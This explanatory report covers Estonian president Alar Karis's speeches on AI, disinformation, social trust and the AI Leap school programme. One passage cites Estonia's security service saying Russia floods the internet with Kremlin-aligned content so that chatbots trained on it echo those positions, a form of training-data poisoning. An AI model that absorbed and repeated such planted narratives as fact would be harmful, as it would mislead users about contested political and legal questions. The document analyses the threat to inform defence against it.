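# Alar Karis on AI, disinformation and the resilience of democratic societies

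## Alar Karis, his office and the Estonian information environment

Alar Karis is an Estonian molecular geneticist who served as president of Estonia from 11 October 2021 to 12 October 2026. While in office he spoke about false information, people's trust in public institutions, and what schools and online platforms should do. Artificial intelligence (AI) features less in these speeches than one might expect from a scientist leading a very digital state, and his remarks on AI-generated content are few and short. In his yearly Independence Day addresses he mostly discussed AI and false information in separate passages, and combining them would attribute to him an argument he did not make.

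### From genetics to the presidency

Karis was born in Tartu in 1958 and came to politics late. According to *H.E. President Alar Karis*, a biography from the United Nations AI programme AI for Good, which lists him as a commissioner, he graduated from the Estonian Agricultural Academy in 1981 and took a master's degree in parasitology in 1987. He then moved into molecular genetics and developmental biology, and worked at universities in Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In 1999 he became a professor at the University of Tartu and co-founded Visgenyx, a company that developed genetically modified organisms for biotech firms and universities.

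He then served as rector of the Estonian University of Life Sciences from 2003 to 2007 and of the University of Tartu from 2007 to 2012. From 2013 to 2018 he was auditor general, the official who checks how the state uses its money and property, and he then directed the Estonian National Museum until 2021. That August the speaker of parliament asked whether he would stand for president. Both governing parties backed him, and parliament elected him with 72 of 101 votes. He belonged to no party. He was the only candidate, which drew complaints about how Estonia chooses its head of state.

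By the summer of 2026, Karis's articles and speeches filled a thousand-page book. *Alar Karis ja eesti ülikooli muutumine* (2026), a review in the cultural weekly Sirp, covered only the 26 pieces on education, most of them from his years as rector, partly because the reviewer suspected that the president might not have written his own speeches. The same could be suspected of most heads of state. The speeches still show which positions Karis took in public, but the doubt about who wrote them is a reason not to read much into a single phrase.

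### What an Estonian president can do

Estonia elects its president indirectly. Under the constitution, which the official gazette Riigi Teataja publishes in English, the 101 members of parliament (the Riigikogu) vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of them. If three rounds produce no winner, the decision passes to a larger body that includes representatives of the municipal councils. The term is five years, and nobody may serve more than two in a row. A president who belongs to a party must suspend their membership.

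Executive power lies with the government, meaning the prime minister and the ministers. The only legislation the president may propose is an amendment to the constitution. So Karis could not introduce a bill on deepfakes, order schools to teach pupils how to check a source, or give instructions to a regulator. The Government Office, which serves the cabinet, coordinates this work together with the education ministry, according to Klesment in *Eesti meediapädevuse aruanne*, the ministry's media literacy report for November 2022 to October 2025.

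The president's strongest legal tool is the right to refuse to promulgate a law by withholding the signature that brings it into force. He may return a law to parliament with his reasons within fourteen days of receiving it. If parliament passes it again unchanged, he must either sign it or ask the Supreme Court to declare it unconstitutional. If the court finds the law constitutional, he must sign it. Daily Baltic's *Karis leaves presidency popular, but foreign policy drew scrutiny* (2026) reports that Karis refused 11 laws and was somewhat more active in this than his predecessors. He took no pride in the number. "Sometimes the political desire is so strong that the Constitution is forgotten," he said.

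Daily Baltic's *Karis wants president to represent Estonia at NATO summits* (2026) summarises a parting interview in which Karis pointed out that a president cannot reject a law merely because he dislikes it or thinks it badly drafted. He also complained that parliament often fixed only the point he had raised. The motor vehicle tax law followed the usual course. Karis refused to sign it in 2024 because he found that it violated equal treatment, parliament amended it, and he signed it six weeks later.

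Karis once used this power on a law concerning hostile foreign influence. Parliament had amended the Churches and Congregations Act to forbid Estonian religious associations from keeping ties with a foreign religious body or leader whose activities threaten the state. The stated purpose was to keep hostile influence operations out of congregations and monasteries, and the debate was largely about links with the Russian Orthodox Church. Karis took the law to the Supreme Court, arguing that the prohibition was too broad and too unclear, and that it excessively restricted freedom of religion and association.

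He lost, though not by much. According to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *The Supreme Court did not declare the Churches and Congregations Act unconstitutional* (2026), the majority agreed that he had "rightly" drawn attention to problems of clarity, but held that courts could interpret the law narrowly enough to contain the danger. Under that reading, the threat must be real, not abstract, and dissolving an association must be a last resort. Six of the seventeen justices would have upheld his petition. The case is useful context for his speeches because it shows him using legal power against a security measure that he thought the legislature had drawn too loosely.

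Everything else he did about disinformation was persuasion. A president can bring people together, support projects and, above all, speak. Karis supported AI Leap, for example, a public-private programme that has given upper-secondary pupils and teachers AI tools and training since September 2025. The constitution makes the president Estonia's representative abroad, but the government conducts foreign policy, and Karis told the public broadcaster ERR that he had felt excluded from shaping it. His speeches are therefore weak evidence of what Estonia's policy was, and his support for an idea is not enough reason to credit him with a similar law or school reform.

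### One term

On 23 June 2026, at the Victory Day parade in Rapla, Karis announced that he would not seek a second term. Estonian World's *Estonia’s president Alar Karis says he will not seek a second term* reports that he told ERR he had promised his family in 2021 to serve only one. Opposition leaders doubted that this was the only reason. Mihhail Kõlvart of the Centre Party blamed the "political intrigues" of an unpopular coalition for the departure of a president with 70 per cent public support, and Urmas Reinsalu of the Isamaa party spoke of months of pressure. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said only that Karis had for some time lacked enough support among the parliamentary parties.

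These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A Norstat poll in May had put Karis first among possible presidents with 39 per cent, far ahead of anyone else. But the public does not elect the president, and a popular incumbent can still fall short of 68 votes in parliament. It remains unclear which consideration mattered most to Karis.

Parliament chose Ülle Madise as his successor on 2 September. She won in the first round with 71 votes, according to Valimised.ee, the state's election site. She had been chancellor of justice, the independent official who reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, and she took office on 12 October. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), an organisation that studies how disinformation behaves around elections, published *Estonia's Presidential Election* (2026) nine days before the vote. It found that disinformation still circulated in Estonia around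 the election, even though the indirect method excluded most of the public from the decision. It described domestic grievance and foreign interference as converging.

### The country he was speaking to

Estonians faced hostile action online long before AI models could write a news story. In April 2007 the government began moving a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and within about a day cyberattacks began that lasted until 19 May. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from the NATO-affiliated strategic communications centre StratCom COE, describes the main method, in which attackers infect large numbers of computers with malicious software and command them all to send requests to one website, which collapses under the load. The first targets included the president, parliament, the police, political parties and large media outlets.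 A more sophisticated wave from 4 May also hit the banks. The attackers used perhaps one to two million hijacked machines in 175 jurisdictions.

Most of the malicious traffic came from Russian-language sources, and Russia refused to help the investigation. The Russian government denied involvement, and experts from NATO and the European Commission found no proof that it had officially taken part. The centre's analysts nevertheless judged that the attacks were very likely a coordinated act of hostility, partly because they coincided with economic pressure from Russia.

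The attack mainly stopped readers from opening the news, rather than making them believe anything false. But the analysts thought that the attackers also wanted to spread confusion and test whether Estonians would lose faith in a state that could not protect them. In the analysts' assessment, this failed. The government responded quickly, with help from allies, which prevented widespread distrust, and the attacks had no significant effect on divisions between Estonia's language groups. Estonia still remembered the three weeks of attacks when Karis discussed cyber conflict in his own speeches.

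Estonia has since moved even more public services online. The German broadcaster DW reported that divorce applications were the last to go digital, and that couples began about 60 per cent of divorces on the new platform after its launch (they must still meet an official in person to finish one). Because people can now reach so much of the state through a website or an app, an attacker who takes these services down, or merely convinces people that they are unsafe, disrupts far more of ordinary life than would have been possible when the services ran on paper.

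Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Estonia's Independence Day, four months after Karis took office. The Estonian government treats disinformation as a security threat, and Klesment describes media literacy in Estonia as part of the country's psychological defence. AI became part of the problem later. *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), covers false stories that 32 fact-checking organisations, including Delfi Estonia, encountered in November 2025. The war and immigration were the most frequent subjects. The title refers to a trend across Europe, and the brief does not measure how much of this material reached Estonians or changed anyone's mind.

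What reaches people in Estonia depends a good deal on who they are. The country has about 286,000 Russian and 74,000 Ukrainian residents. Klesment reports the results of a population survey that the Government Office commissioned and that pollsters carried out on 17–21 September 2025:

| | Ethnic Estonians | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Leading news source | Estonian-language television, 68% | Social media, 50% |
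| Second news source | Estonian news portals, 58% | Estonian news portals, 46% |
| Support NATO membership | 94% | 50% |
| Condemn Russia's military action in Ukraine | 94% | 53% |

Only 14 per cent of residents who were not ethnic Estonians relied on television channels or news portals based in Russia, and this reliance had fallen. On social media, ethnic Estonians mostly followed the official accounts of news organisations, while other residents more often followed bloggers, influencers or independent journalists.

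Klesment takes the figures as a clear sign that the information environment shapes people's view of the world. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show it, because people also choose sources that suit the views they already hold, and family history or citizenship could influence both. The survey also divides respondents by ethnicity rather than language, so "other residents" can include both Russians and Ukrainians, who may see the war very differently. The figures do show a practical difficulty for a president who relied mainly on speeches, since the leading news source was Estonian-language television for one part of his public and social media for the other.

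### The terms

People use the terms in this field loosely, so an invented example may help. Suppose someone forges a letter in which a ministry announces a freeze on savings accounts.

Someone who posts the letter knowing it to be forged spreads disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread in order to deceive. A pensioner who believes it and forwards it to her family spreads misinformation, which is false content passed on without that intent. Juhansoo (2025), a media literacy specialist writing in the Estonian parliament's journal, makes the same distinction. The letter is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing something about the sender.

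If an AI model wrote the letter, it is also AI-generated content, a term that covers text, images, sound and video. A synthetic video in which the minister seems to read the letter aloud is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated content that imitates a real person. Plenty of AI-generated content is true or at least harmless, and people also produce a lot of disinformation without AI.

Information warfare is a hostile state's use of information to divide, frighten or mislead another society. The forgery would count as information warfare if a foreign intelligence service commissioned it to cause a run on the banks. Hybrid war is a wider term for hostile action short of open armed attack, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. The forgery would be part of a hybrid war if the same state also knocked out the banks' websites that afternoon. Both terms apply only if a state is behind the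 act, which can be hard to prove, as it was after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

Resilience is a society's ability to keep functioning and keep its people's trust under such pressure. In the example, the banks are working again by evening and no queues form outside them. Media literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information, including judging who made it and why. A customer shows media literacy by looking for the announcement on the ministry's own site before forwarding it. Estonia's Media Services Act defines media literacy more narrowly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to use media effectively and safely, and does not mention who made the information or why.

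### The speeches and interviews

Karis seems to have said nothing in public about AI or disinformation since he left office. In a conversation on the radio station Vikerraadio, the subject of Daily Baltic's *Alar Karis says chance shaped his life and recalls childhood* (2026) on 23 November, he talked about his family and his early years. The material therefore comes from his presidency, and the occasions include:

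- 24 February, each year from 2022 to 2026: the Independence Day address, to the nation.
- 15 May 2026: the Lennart Meri Conference in Tallinn, to an annual security policy forum, covered in Polskie Radio's *Estonia's Karis says autocracies better at ‘wielding the sword’* (2026).
- 23 June 2026: the Victory Day parade in Rapla, to troops and the public.
- 20 August 2026: the 35th anniversary of restored independence, to guests in the rose garden at Kadriorg, the presidential seat in Tallinn, covered in Деловые ведомости's *Президент предостерег Эстонию от усталости и инертности* (2026).
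- October 2026: a parting interview with ERR, for the audience of the public broadcaster.

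## How Karis described the threat: foreign manipulation and domestic distrust

Karis described two dangers, mostly to different audiences. At conferences he warned diplomats and security specialists about hostile states that attack computer systems and spread lies. On Independence Day he talked to Estonians about their own tempers and about a state that did not always explain itself. He linked the two dangers only a few times, and briefly.

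### Hostile states

In May 2023, Karis opened CyCon, a yearly conference on cyber conflict run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. His speech was mainly about computer systems. According to the text in the Office of the President of the Republic of Estonia's *President of the Republic at the opening of CyCon 2023* (2023), denial-of-service attacks in Estonia, which had also suffered them in 2007, increased by 300 per cent in 2022. ERR News' *President Karis* (2023) gave the same figure for all cyberattacks, a much broader claim than his.

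Karis drew his main conclusion from Ukraine, where Russia had attacked power grids, railways and telecom companies. Private firms run most of Estonia's critical infrastructure, so the government cannot protect it alone. He therefore called for "a whole of society effort" in peace as well as war. He mentioned manipulation in only part of one sentence, saying that Russia had blocked access to reliable information in Ukraine and worked to undermine trust in the Ukrainian state's resilience.

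One case in the speech involves both of the dangers Karis described. A Soviet tank stood in the border city of Narva as a monument to the Red Army's arrival in 1944. Karis explained that it reminded Estonians of a brutal invasion and many Russian speakers of a great victory, and that the war in Ukraine had made it more divisive than at any time since 1991. In August 2022 the government moved it to a museum. The largest denial-of-service attacks in Estonia's history followed, though most people never noticed them. Karis presented the attacks as retaliation for the decision to move the tank, rather than as an enemy's attempt to exploit the division over it.

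Manipulation was more prominent in Karis's remarks a year later. As Alexander Martin reported in *All democracies 'struggling' with foreign manipulation, warns Estonian president*, Karis told CyCon in May 2024 that every democracy was struggling with "new ways of foreign manipulation through internet platforms", and that adversaries could now subvert Estonian society cheaply and covertly. He added that high-impact cyber incidents in Estonia had risen by 25 per cent in 2023. Such incidents, including break-ins and outages, can increase without a rise in manipulation, and Martin quotes no figure for manipulation itself.

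In February 2024, at the annual conference of the Estonian Institute of Human Rights, Karis gave his clearest account of what the manipulators want. The Baltic Times' *Estonian president* (2024) quotes him as saying that authoritarian regimes "use words as weapons" against democracies, in disinformation campaigns meant to increase divisions and confrontation and to instil fear. The reported remarks include no example of a campaign that achieved this in Estonia.

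His speech at the Lennart Meri Conference on 15 May 2026, which the conference lists as *Let us put Europe in the lead*, was broader. Polskie Radio reports that he saw the values of the free world under attack from several directions, and thought autocracies better "at wielding the sword" than democracies at "raising the shield". He seems to have had mostly material defences in mind. He called for a larger European defence industry that works closely with Ukraine's, and for Ukraine to join the EU. He also argued against giving Russia any hope that aggression would pay off, including through participation in international sport and culture. That August he told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal that Estonia's main weakness was civil defence and a shortage of shelters. He treated disinformation as one threat among several, and apparently not the one that worried him most.

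### The small place of AI

Karis barely mentioned AI when describing these threats. He did not mention it in the 2023 keynote. At the 2024 conference, Mart Noorma, director of the centre that runs CyCon, called AI and cloud technologies the "stars" of the event and warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks, according to Estonian World's *Cyber defence conference CyCon focuses on evolving threats* (2024). Martin quotes Karis, but none of the quoted remarks concern AI. In July 2025, however, Karis said that AI can be a tool of hybrid war.

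Arab News reports that at the 2026 World Governments Summit in Dubai, Karis wanted every AI project to include cyber security and legal accountability from the beginning, and feared that the tension and brutality in the world would affect AI itself. He said an AI model should understand right and wrong, and should interpret the principles of the UN Charter, such as sovereignty and the right to self-defence, as the founders understood them and as member states understand them today. Otherwise, he said, "malicious interpretations" might prevail unnoticed and come to seem reasonable to large numbers of people.

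This worry concerns what a model's answers present as true or lawful, rather than people using a model to forge videos. For example, a chatbot asked whether Russia had a right to invade Ukraine might repeat Moscow's justification, even if nobody set out to deceive that particular user.

The Estonian Internal Security Service (KAPO, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Its annual review reports that Russia aims to saturate the internet with content that matches the Kremlin's positions, so that chatbots trained on it will give matching answers. Karis did not mention this tactic in the remarks that Arab News reported, so linking it to his warning is an inference, though it makes a rather abstract warning more concrete.

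Karis discussed AI, foreign manipulation and trust but barely connected them. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief and a former Estonian prime minister, has linked them far more directly. In a keynote speech on foreign manipulation, Kallas (2026) said that AI tools produce manipulative content quickly, cheaply and in bulk. Her example was Romania's 2024 election, in which she said thousands of AI-powered bot accounts flooded platforms with deepfakes as part of a Russia-backed campaign. On trust, she argued that people who cannot tell what is true are easy to manipulate.

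### Trust and belonging at home

Karis gave his first Independence Day address on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but he spent most of it on Estonia, where people were angry about pandemic restrictions. In the text that Estonian World published, Karis defended the right to protest and condemned those who set up mock gallows or attacked cashiers, doctors, police officers and journalists. He said it was "easy to split and divide" but hard to listen and speak calmly, and he counted himself among those who needed to improve.

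Karis thought that protests ostensibly about Covid rules expressed a wider exhaustion with energy bills, delayed medical treatment and quarrels in the governing coalition. He thought people who refused vaccination were confused and perhaps felt that nobody had taken the side of ordinary people. Disinformation played no part in his explanation of the anger. He also criticised politicians for making decisions that were no longer based on science.

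In his 2025 address, Karis called citizens' trust in their state an "inalienable aspect of security". He argued that if the state is honest and people can understand it, they will see why they should defend it and pay for its defence. A state can lose this trust through its own conduct, even without foreign manipulation. Karis warned against curbing rights merely to give an impression of security, and against changing voting rules shortly before an election, because that would affect the vote's credibility. He also complained that Estonians no longer held public debates but instead brandished headlines and placards.

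Karis gave the most detail in his 2026 address. He cited studies in which one in four residents, including 40 per cent of those who were not ethnic Estonians, felt they were not part of Estonian society. He had raised the problem with the leaders of every party in parliament and stressed that decisions should be transparent and follow thorough analysis.

The problem extends beyond the Russian-speaking minority. Ethnic Estonians make up roughly 70 per cent of the population, so the two figures together imply that a little under one in five of them also feel left out. By that rough arithmetic, they account for about half of all the people who feel this way.

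Karis also described how Estonians drive each other into silence by quarrelling. One harsh word provokes a harsher one, and before an election somebody revives an old dispute because it wins votes. People become afraid to say what they think, and then they stop caring. He asked politicians and other public figures not to divide society for short-term gains.

### How distrust could help an outsider

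The usual argument is that foreign manipulation exploits domestic distrust and deepens it. Some people already resent the government or feel that the country is not theirs. A hostile state finds their grievance and repeats it, adding false details that make it worse. When the government denies those details, people who distrust it do not believe the denial and come to trust it even less. Where trust is high, people will accept a correction of the same lie.

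Karis stated parts of this argument. In 2022 he said that the virus, energy prices and Estonia's eastern neighbour were all generating and amplifying tension, which makes Russia one of three causes of domestic strain. In February 2024 he said that authoritarian regimes aim to increase divisions, and in 2026 that "external peace also depends on the preservation of internal peace". The argument also requires that people who feel excluded are more likely to believe a foreign lie. He did not say this in these speeches, so it is an inference, as is any role for AI in the argument.

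The Government Office of Estonia says Russia uses disinformation to amplify domestic problems, undermine trust and polarise communities. KAPO, Estonia's Internal Security Service, calls trust one of the most effective layers of protection, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) lists resilience among the qualities Russia fears most.

KAPO adds that Russia creates new conflicts as well as amplifying old ones. For example, Russia's foreign ministry sent a diplomatic note about red paint reportedly splashed on 40 war graves at a military cemetery in Tallinn. An expert assessment found that the red was algae, which is common in Estonia's climate.

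These accounts describe Russian aims and methods. It would take surveys or experiments to show whether distrustful people are easier to fool, and Karis cited none.

### Is the main danger foreign or home-grown?

KAPO's review names Russia as the principal adversary and traces threats to internal security largely to a volatile external environment. Its examples from 2025 include bomb threats and a campaign against the local community in Narva, both cheap to run and carried out on Telegram. DFRLab's *Fabricated EU economic loss counter used to undermine sanctions support in Estonia* (2026) describes a worldwide pro-Kremlin campaign that spread the unfounded claim that sanctions against Russia cost the EU €65–135 million a day. The claim circulated in Estonia's Russian-language information space before the municipal elections of October 2025.

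A counterintelligence service looks for foreign agents, however, so it will find more foreign causes than a pollster would. Some of KAPO's findings also give less reason for alarm. It reports that expelling Kremlin-linked activists has significantly reduced Russia's ability to run influence operations in Estonia. Its 2025 yearbook, covered in ERR News' *ISS*, described a shrinking and ageing base of Kremlin supporters, which had led Russia to turn to younger Russian speakers.

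Estonians also produce false information without foreign help. Re:Baltica's *United Front* covers politicians in Estonia and Latvia who exploited fear before elections, partly with false claims about wind farms. EKRE, an Estonian nationalist party, talked about turbines so much that other parties had to take a position. Populists in both countries also spread the idea of stolen elections. Other people spread false information to make money. Zbytniewska's *Putin and Trump cast as champions of traditional values* lists sellers of webinars and "magic" items among Estonia's main spreaders of disinformation, alongside Russia, the United States and domestic groups.

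Sometimes a rumour spreads with hardly a culprit. EU DisinfoLab (2025) reports that on 16 March 2020, Estonians warned each other on social networks that a press release at 4 p.m. would announce a curfew in Harju County, the region around Tallinn. By noon, versions of the rumour had the curfew covering the whole country, only the capital, or the small town of Keila. People named the security police, the president's office or the interior ministry as the source. EU DisinfoLab attributes such episodes to panic and a lack of quick official information.

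The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief on the 2026 presidential election covers both kinds of source. GDI drew on monitoring of social media and Telegram, reporting by Propastop, an Estonian site that tracks propaganda, and a threat report from the EU's diplomatic service. This method can show which stories were circulating but not how many people believed them, and GDI gives very little information about how many people saw them.

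The two main narratives about the election were domestic. One was the claim that the process behind Ülle Madise's candidacy amounted to dictatorship. The other was the claim that the authorities, including Karis, had invented a Russian threat to justify defence spending. GDI found no significant foreign campaign against the vote and thought the indirect electoral system made such a campaign less attractive.

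Foreign channels focused on other subjects. Propastop had examined 1,799 articles published over three months by the Estonian branch of the Pravda Network, which repackages Russian state media, military bloggers and anonymous Telegram posts as Estonian-branded web pages. One theme that intensified in the material GDI covered was the supposed persecution of Russian speakers. Those making the claim cited the switch to Estonian-language education as evidence, and extreme versions included claims of genocide. Accounts on several platforms also promoted a fictitious "Narva People's Republic", which had its own flags, though few people saw it and nobody has established who was behind it.

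One of GDI's cases involved AI. On 6 August 2026, accounts on X spread a fabricated report that a Ukrainian drone had come down near Ämari Air Base and destroyed two Portuguese F-16 fighters. Its makers had cloned a real defence-news website and combined genuine footage of the Estonian Defence Forces with AI-generated images of burning aircraft. Karis's remark about AI and hybrid war would apply to this case if a state was responsible.

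GDI concludes that foreign actors were targeting Estonia's social divisions rather than the vote. This fits the argument that they exploit existing distrust, but does not show that they caused that distrust. The education reform is a real policy that some parents would resent even if the Pravda Network did not exist.

The label "domestic" can also be misleading. Fringe Estonian outlets spread the accusation that officials had invented the Russian threat, but the accusation also suits the Kremlin. KAPO reports that Russia tries to persuade people to present its narratives as their own because local voices are more convincing. Sorting claims by who posts them will therefore miss some foreign operations. Sorting them by whom they benefit would be worse, because it would classify every Estonian who doubts the defence budget as a Russian asset.

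### What would separate the causes

Direct evidence of who commissioned a story would settle individual cases, but few Telegram posts will leave such evidence. KAPO describes one case where it existed. Svetlana Burceva, an Estonian citizen, wrote under a pseudonym for Baltnews, part of a Russian state media group, and an editor there gave her assignments and specified the tone. A court sentenced her to six years in prison for treason and sanctions violations, and her appeal to the Supreme Court was pending when KAPO wrote its review.

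Timing can help show whether a complaint began in Estonia or abroad. If Estonian parents were complaining about the education reform for weeks before the Pravda Network took it up, the network was repeating an existing grievance. If the complaint appeared first on Russian channels and then spread in Estonia in the same words, it probably came from abroad.

After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Estonia restricted Kremlin-controlled channels, and residents who are not ethnic Estonians came to rely less on media based in Russia. Yet Karis said in 2026 that the sense of inclusion had fallen over the last few years. If those channels had been the main source of alienation, people should feel more included by now.

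This counts somewhat against the view that the trouble comes mainly from abroad. Propaganda moved to social media in the same years as a war nearby, high energy prices and the change of language in schools, any of which could have made people feel less at home. The evidence so far is consistent with Russia mostly exploiting grievances Estonians already have and occasionally inventing one. To be more certain, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, record what they read and watch, and see whether their trust in the state falls before or after they turn to hostile sources.

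## Education and critical reading as his main defence

Karis put most of his hopes in readers' ability to recognise falsehoods, whether from Moscow or from a neighbour. He returned to schools, books and learning in speech after speech, and in 2026 he called education the only way he knew to preserve what the Estonian constitution protects.

### The case for the careful reader

In his 2025 Independence Day address, *An industrious spirit and smart action will lead us forward*, Karis said that critical reading becomes more important as people are surrounded by more writing. Estonians who neglected it, he said, might read themselves "more foolish than before". He added that the internet, radio and television do not produce their content by themselves, and that people have to look "between the lines and beyond the screens", where they will sometimes find hatred and outright lies.

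He had discussed AI a little earlier in the same address, while talking about schools. He said that "a smart nation does not delegate thinking to machines" but uses them to build on its strengths and remove its weaknesses. He did not mention false information in the passage on AI, or AI in the passage on reading.

In a Euronews interview that July, reported by Davies in *‘You shouldn’t be scared of the unknown’*, Karis said that a hybrid war was already going on and that AI could be one of its tools. Estonia therefore had to develop critical thinking, he said, "and that's why we start with schools and teachers". This was the closest he came to presenting education as a defence against manipulation with AI, and it was one answer in an interview mostly about classrooms.

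Karis could have argued more fully for this idea. Most other defences begin only after someone has identified a falsehood. A fact-checker needs time to investigate, and a regulator can block only the sites it knows about. No public office could have kept up with the curfew rumour of March 2020, but anyone who asked who had announced the curfew, and where, had an immediate reason to stop forwarding it.

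Good judgement also helps where the state should not act. Plenty of misleading material is legal, such as a true figure given without its context or a politician's exaggeration about wind turbines. Readers who can weigh a claim can judge this material for themselves. A democracy cannot ban all of it without appointing somebody to decide what citizens may hear.

The main weakness of this defence is that critical reading takes a lot of work. People see far more claims in a day than they can check, and they are least inclined to check the ones they like. Karis's case therefore depends on whether schools can teach the habit of checking well enough that people keep it outside the classroom.

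### From a "wise man" to AI Leap

Karis's early remarks on AI were enthusiastic. In his 2024 address, *Our courage gives us certainty that Estonia remains Estonia*, he predicted that within a few years everyone would have a "wise man in our pocket", then said that this wise man was already in people's phones. He wanted pupils to have guaranteed access to AI, just as they have access to sports fields. He also wanted AI systems to know the Estonian language, culture and history well, because he thought the survival of the language depended on it. He worried that Estonia would dawdle and lose jobs to faster competitors, but did not raise deception as a concern.

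Karis later said that he then invited the founders of Estonia's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, to discuss the economy, and that somebody suggested giving every pupil unlimited access to the best AI models. In the 2025 address he announced that entrepreneurs, educators and the education minister would meet at his residence the next day to launch the programme that became AI Leap.

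Apolitical's *AI Leap* lists three parts: a learning application for pupils, training for teachers, and research into whether either works. Davies reported a plan to start with 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers in September 2025. Vocational schools would follow in September 2026, as part of an expansion to another 38,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers.

The number of pupils in the first year was close to the number planned. PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, a Hungarian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades received free access to ChatGPT. The learning application reached schools by February 2026. Karis credited it to Estonia's own experts and researchers, but Apolitical describes it as built with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu.

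Vocational schools were next in line to join AI Leap. Ivo Visak, the head of the programme, said in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, that he knew of no vocational school that did not want to join. Basic schools, which teach younger children, were still waiting, although Visak acknowledged that their pupils already used AI on a massive scale.

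Upper-secondary pupils had also started using AI before the programme began. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), 90 per cent of them had used it for learning by early 2024, while 47 per cent of teachers had still never used it in their work ten months later. By spring 2026, 95 per cent of nearly 800 surveyed teachers had used it in their work, but they came from AI Leap's teacher programme and were probably keener on AI than the average teacher.

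In his 2026 Independence Day address, *The future depends on the choices each of us makes*, Karis said the programme's aim had been "access for all", so that no pupil would go without for lack of a paid account or a new device. He said the gap in AI education would have grown exponentially without the programme, but gave no figures. Nearly all pupils were already using AI, so if the programme narrowed the gap, it would have done so mainly by giving poorer pupils better tools and everyone some guidance.

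The guidance has been uneven. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports on visits to five upper-secondary schools between February and April and interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers. The biggest surprise was how much the schools differed. At some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few for a national estimate, but they show that a free licence does not ensure equal use.

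Estonian World had a different complaint about the 2026 address, which it called careful and responsible but short of vision. It used the AI passage as an example, describing the president's instinct as "preventative rather than visionary". That description is fair, but it is a weaker criticism if the subject is disinformation, where prevention is most of what a school can offer. A more serious problem for Karis's case is that he presented access to AI tools as an achievement without saying whether pupils had become better at judging what the tools produced.

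### Do chatbots weaken thinking?

There is a tension between asking citizens to think for themselves and giving every teenager a machine that will write their essays. Davies raised studies suggesting that chatbots can affect critical thinking, and Karis largely conceded the point. He said that someone who stops reading books and uses only a chatbot is "getting dumber", and that schools therefore have to teach people to use it smartly. In his speech of 20 August 2025, *Estonia stands upon freedom, education and culture*, Karis (2025) said that "AI must cultivate our wisdom, not ignorance."

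He made the same argument abroad. New India Abroad's *Education Key to Responsible AI Use* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi that human intelligence matters more than machine intelligence. He also called data and technology literacy the foundation of modern democracy.

A Finnish study gives his reply some support. The Ukrainian site InternetUA describes how researchers at the University of Eastern Finland examined a university exam in which students could use AI if they declared it. Of 891 students, 159 did. Some handed the task to AI and lightly edited the result. A smaller number wrote their own answer first and then asked AI what was missing. On a data-analysis task worth six points, the average scores were:

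| How students worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gave the task to AI | 3.8 |
| Did not use AI | 4.6 |
| Wrote first, then asked AI for feedback | 5.5 |

Students using the same tool got both the worst and the best results. But they chose how to use it, and those who wrote first may have been better organised. The researchers also attributed much of the gap to the marking scheme, which rewarded use of the course material, while AI's definitions were fluent but general.

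Evidence from Estonia is less encouraging. *AI may hinder students performance* (Research in Estonia, 2025) reports on a University of Tartu study of 231 students on a programming course. Here too, another explanation is possible, because struggling students have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the tool. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a set of measures for tracking how pupils learn with AI over time, developed with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. A randomised trial to validate the measures is under way. OpenAI supplies the technology and helped design the measures, so it matters that outside researchers can inspect the results. Even a good result might not test Karis's claim, because a pupil can learn chemistry better with a chatbot and still fail to recognise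 a hostile source.

AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which completed it in June 2026. The experts studied documents, interviewed people involved in the programme and described twelve things that could go wrong, without claiming that any would. They include dishonest schoolwork, a weaker relationship between teacher and pupil, and "value drift", in which an application controlled by an outside company passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Karis had voiced a similar worry in Dubai about how AI models interpret the UN Charter. The experts concluded that AI can greatly strengthen Estonian education, but only if educational goals guide the technology.

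Pupils seem to want some of the same limits. AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 pupils at 18 schools in spring 2026. The pupils most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

### Does teaching people to judge information work?

Media literacy lessons generally make people more resistant to misinformation, at least for a while. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. The lessons reduced belief in false claims by 0.27 standard deviations and improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.76. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. An effect of 0.27 would make the average participant better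 at resisting false claims than roughly 61 per cent of people who had no lesson, which is useful but modest.

A quick test after a short lesson is weak evidence of what a teenager will remember next year. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on something closer to schooling, with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The treatment group took a four-month course on health misinformation and became better at telling true information from false. The effect was still there four months after the course and extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. The pupils' parents also improved.

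The Bihar result is probably the best evidence for Karis's position, because it suggests that children can learn a general skill and take it home. But pupils in Bihar and Estonia differ a great deal, and four months is short compared with an adult life.

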